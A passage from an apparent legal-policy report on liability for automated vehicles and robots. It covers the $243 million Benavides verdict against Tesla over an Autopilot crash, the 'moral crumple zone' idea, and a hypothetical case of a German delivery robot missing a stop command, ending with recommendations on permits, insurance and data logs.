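| Tesla | 33% | About $43 million | $200 million |

Tesla therefore owes about $243 million. Most of this is punitive damages, and the rest is compensation for Tesla's share of the fault. The EU Directive provides no punitive damages, but under it a driver's mistake does not reduce what the maker of a defective product owes to other people. If the injuries were valued the same, the maker would owe the full $129 million and could try to recover part of it from the driver.

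Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. Its latest entry is from 9 July, when Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million.

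The fullest case against the verdict comes from business groups, in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They point out that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's assistance, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Florida law judges a design by what was known at the time. They also warn that if adding one safety feature exposes a company to claims for leaving out others, companies will add fewer.

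The point about the accelerator is strong, but some of the missing features were possible in 2019. General Motors was already selling Super Cruise, which used a camera to check that the driver was watching and worked only on mapped motorways, so it would not have engaged on the road in Key Largo. It is harder to say whether McGee would have reached for his phone if he had been driving without assistance.

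### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a complex system fails, the nearest human may take the blame for something they barely controlled. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Benavides only partly fits this idea. The jury put two-thirds of the fault on McGee, the nearest human, and Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes Tesla's approach as a "blame the driver" strategy. But McGee had a good deal of control, since he could have left the phone on the floor and his foot was on the accelerator. The jury also rejected the argument that his mistakes cleared Tesla. The criminal case after Uber's fatal crash in Tempe fits Elish's idea better, because prosecutors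 charged the operator but not Uber, which had removed several safeguards. Still, the operator could also have prevented the crash by watching the road.

Sometimes a human is rightly blamed. In a fatal crash in Texas, the NTSB found that a Tesla driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. To decide whether a person is at fault, a court needs records of what they could see, what they did and how long they had to react.

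### A delivery robot with an overdue update

Suppose a grocery robot enters service in Germany in January 2027. On 1 March, its software supplier discovers that the robot can miss a stop command while downloading a map. The maker offers an update on 10 March, but the operator postpones it twice to keep the fleet working. On 2 April, the supervisor sees the robot heading for a pedestrian who is standing still, and presses stop. The robot misses the command and breaks the pedestrian's leg.

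Whether the flaw caused the injury depends on when the supervisor pressed the button. At 1.5 metres a second, with the delay and braking time used earlier, the robot needs about 1.5 metres to stop after a command. If the supervisor pressed the button four seconds before impact, the robot was still 6 metres away, and a working stop would have prevented the injury. With only half a second left, the robot was 0.75 metres away and would have hit the pedestrian even with a working stop, though a little more slowly.

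| Party | Claim | Likely defence | Record that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | The robot was defective | The operator did not install the fix | Software versions, and the date of the update offer |
| Software supplier | Its component was defective | The maker's design or instructions caused the flaw | The specification and test results |
| Operator | It carelessly ran a robot without a safety update | The maker did not say the update was urgent | The update notice and the operator's reply |
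| Supervisor | They pressed stop too late | They pressed it in time | The control centre's command log |

The maker's defence is probably weak. If the flaw was in the software in January, the maker supplied a defective robot, and offering a repair in March did not change that. The defence would be stronger if the robot had been safe in January and became dangerous only because attackers found a new method in March. The Directive does not hold a maker liable for harm caused by the owner's failure to install a security update that the maker supplied.

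The pedestrian has two further arguments against the maker. Even without a stop command, the robot should have detected a person in its path, so hitting them may count as an obvious malfunction. The maker could have chosen a passive stop, which does not depend on a stop command getting through.

If the maker and the supplier are both liable, the injured pedestrian can claim the full amount from either. Suppose the injury costs €60,000 and a court considers the operator 60% to blame. The maker still owes the pedestrian €60,000, but may be able to recover €36,000 from the operator under national law. The maker may not be able to recover anything from a small software supplier if the maker gave up that right in their contract.

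The claim against the operator is for negligence, so the Directive's presumptions do not apply. If the operator has lost the update notice and its own reply, the pedestrian may struggle to prove that the operator knew about the danger. An employer would normally pay for harm caused by a supervisor's carelessness at work. But if nobody kept the command log, the supervisor has no evidence beyond their own word that they pressed the button in time, and could easily become the moral crumple zone.

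### What to settle before the first trip

The permit should name one company that is liable for any harm the robot causes. That company should compensate injured people first, and can then recover money from its suppliers. It needs a legal presence in the country, and the permit should lapse if the company closes or transfers the fleet to someone else.

The company also needs enough insurance. California requires manufacturers to show that they can pay $5 million in court judgments, through insurance, their own funds or a bond, but the Benavides jury put compensation for a single crash at $129 million. Insurance also has to allow for a fault that affects many machines at once. If a bad update led a fleet to injure 30 people and each claimed €400,000, the claims would total €12 million. A policy that paid at most €5 million per event would leave €7 million unpaid.

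The company has to keep logs for as long as they might be needed to settle a claim. Under the Directive, people have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. Most claims expire ten years after the product entered the market. At the rate Eide and Holt calculated, ten years of readings would fill about 30 gigabytes per robot. The company can still delete camera images early, except those recorded around any contact, sudden braking or stop. In the example, the robot never registered the stop command, so its log would show nothing unusual. The control centre therefore has to keep a separate record, with its clock matched to the robot's.

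Finally, investigators need to get the data without relying on the company's goodwill. In October 2025, the judge in Benavides sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. According to Electrek, an independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla told the plaintiffs did not exist. The UN rules will require a data recorder in automated cars, but a pavement robot may have one only if the permit requires it. The permit should also require the company to send an independent body a complete copy of the data within a day of any injury, along with the software needed to read it.
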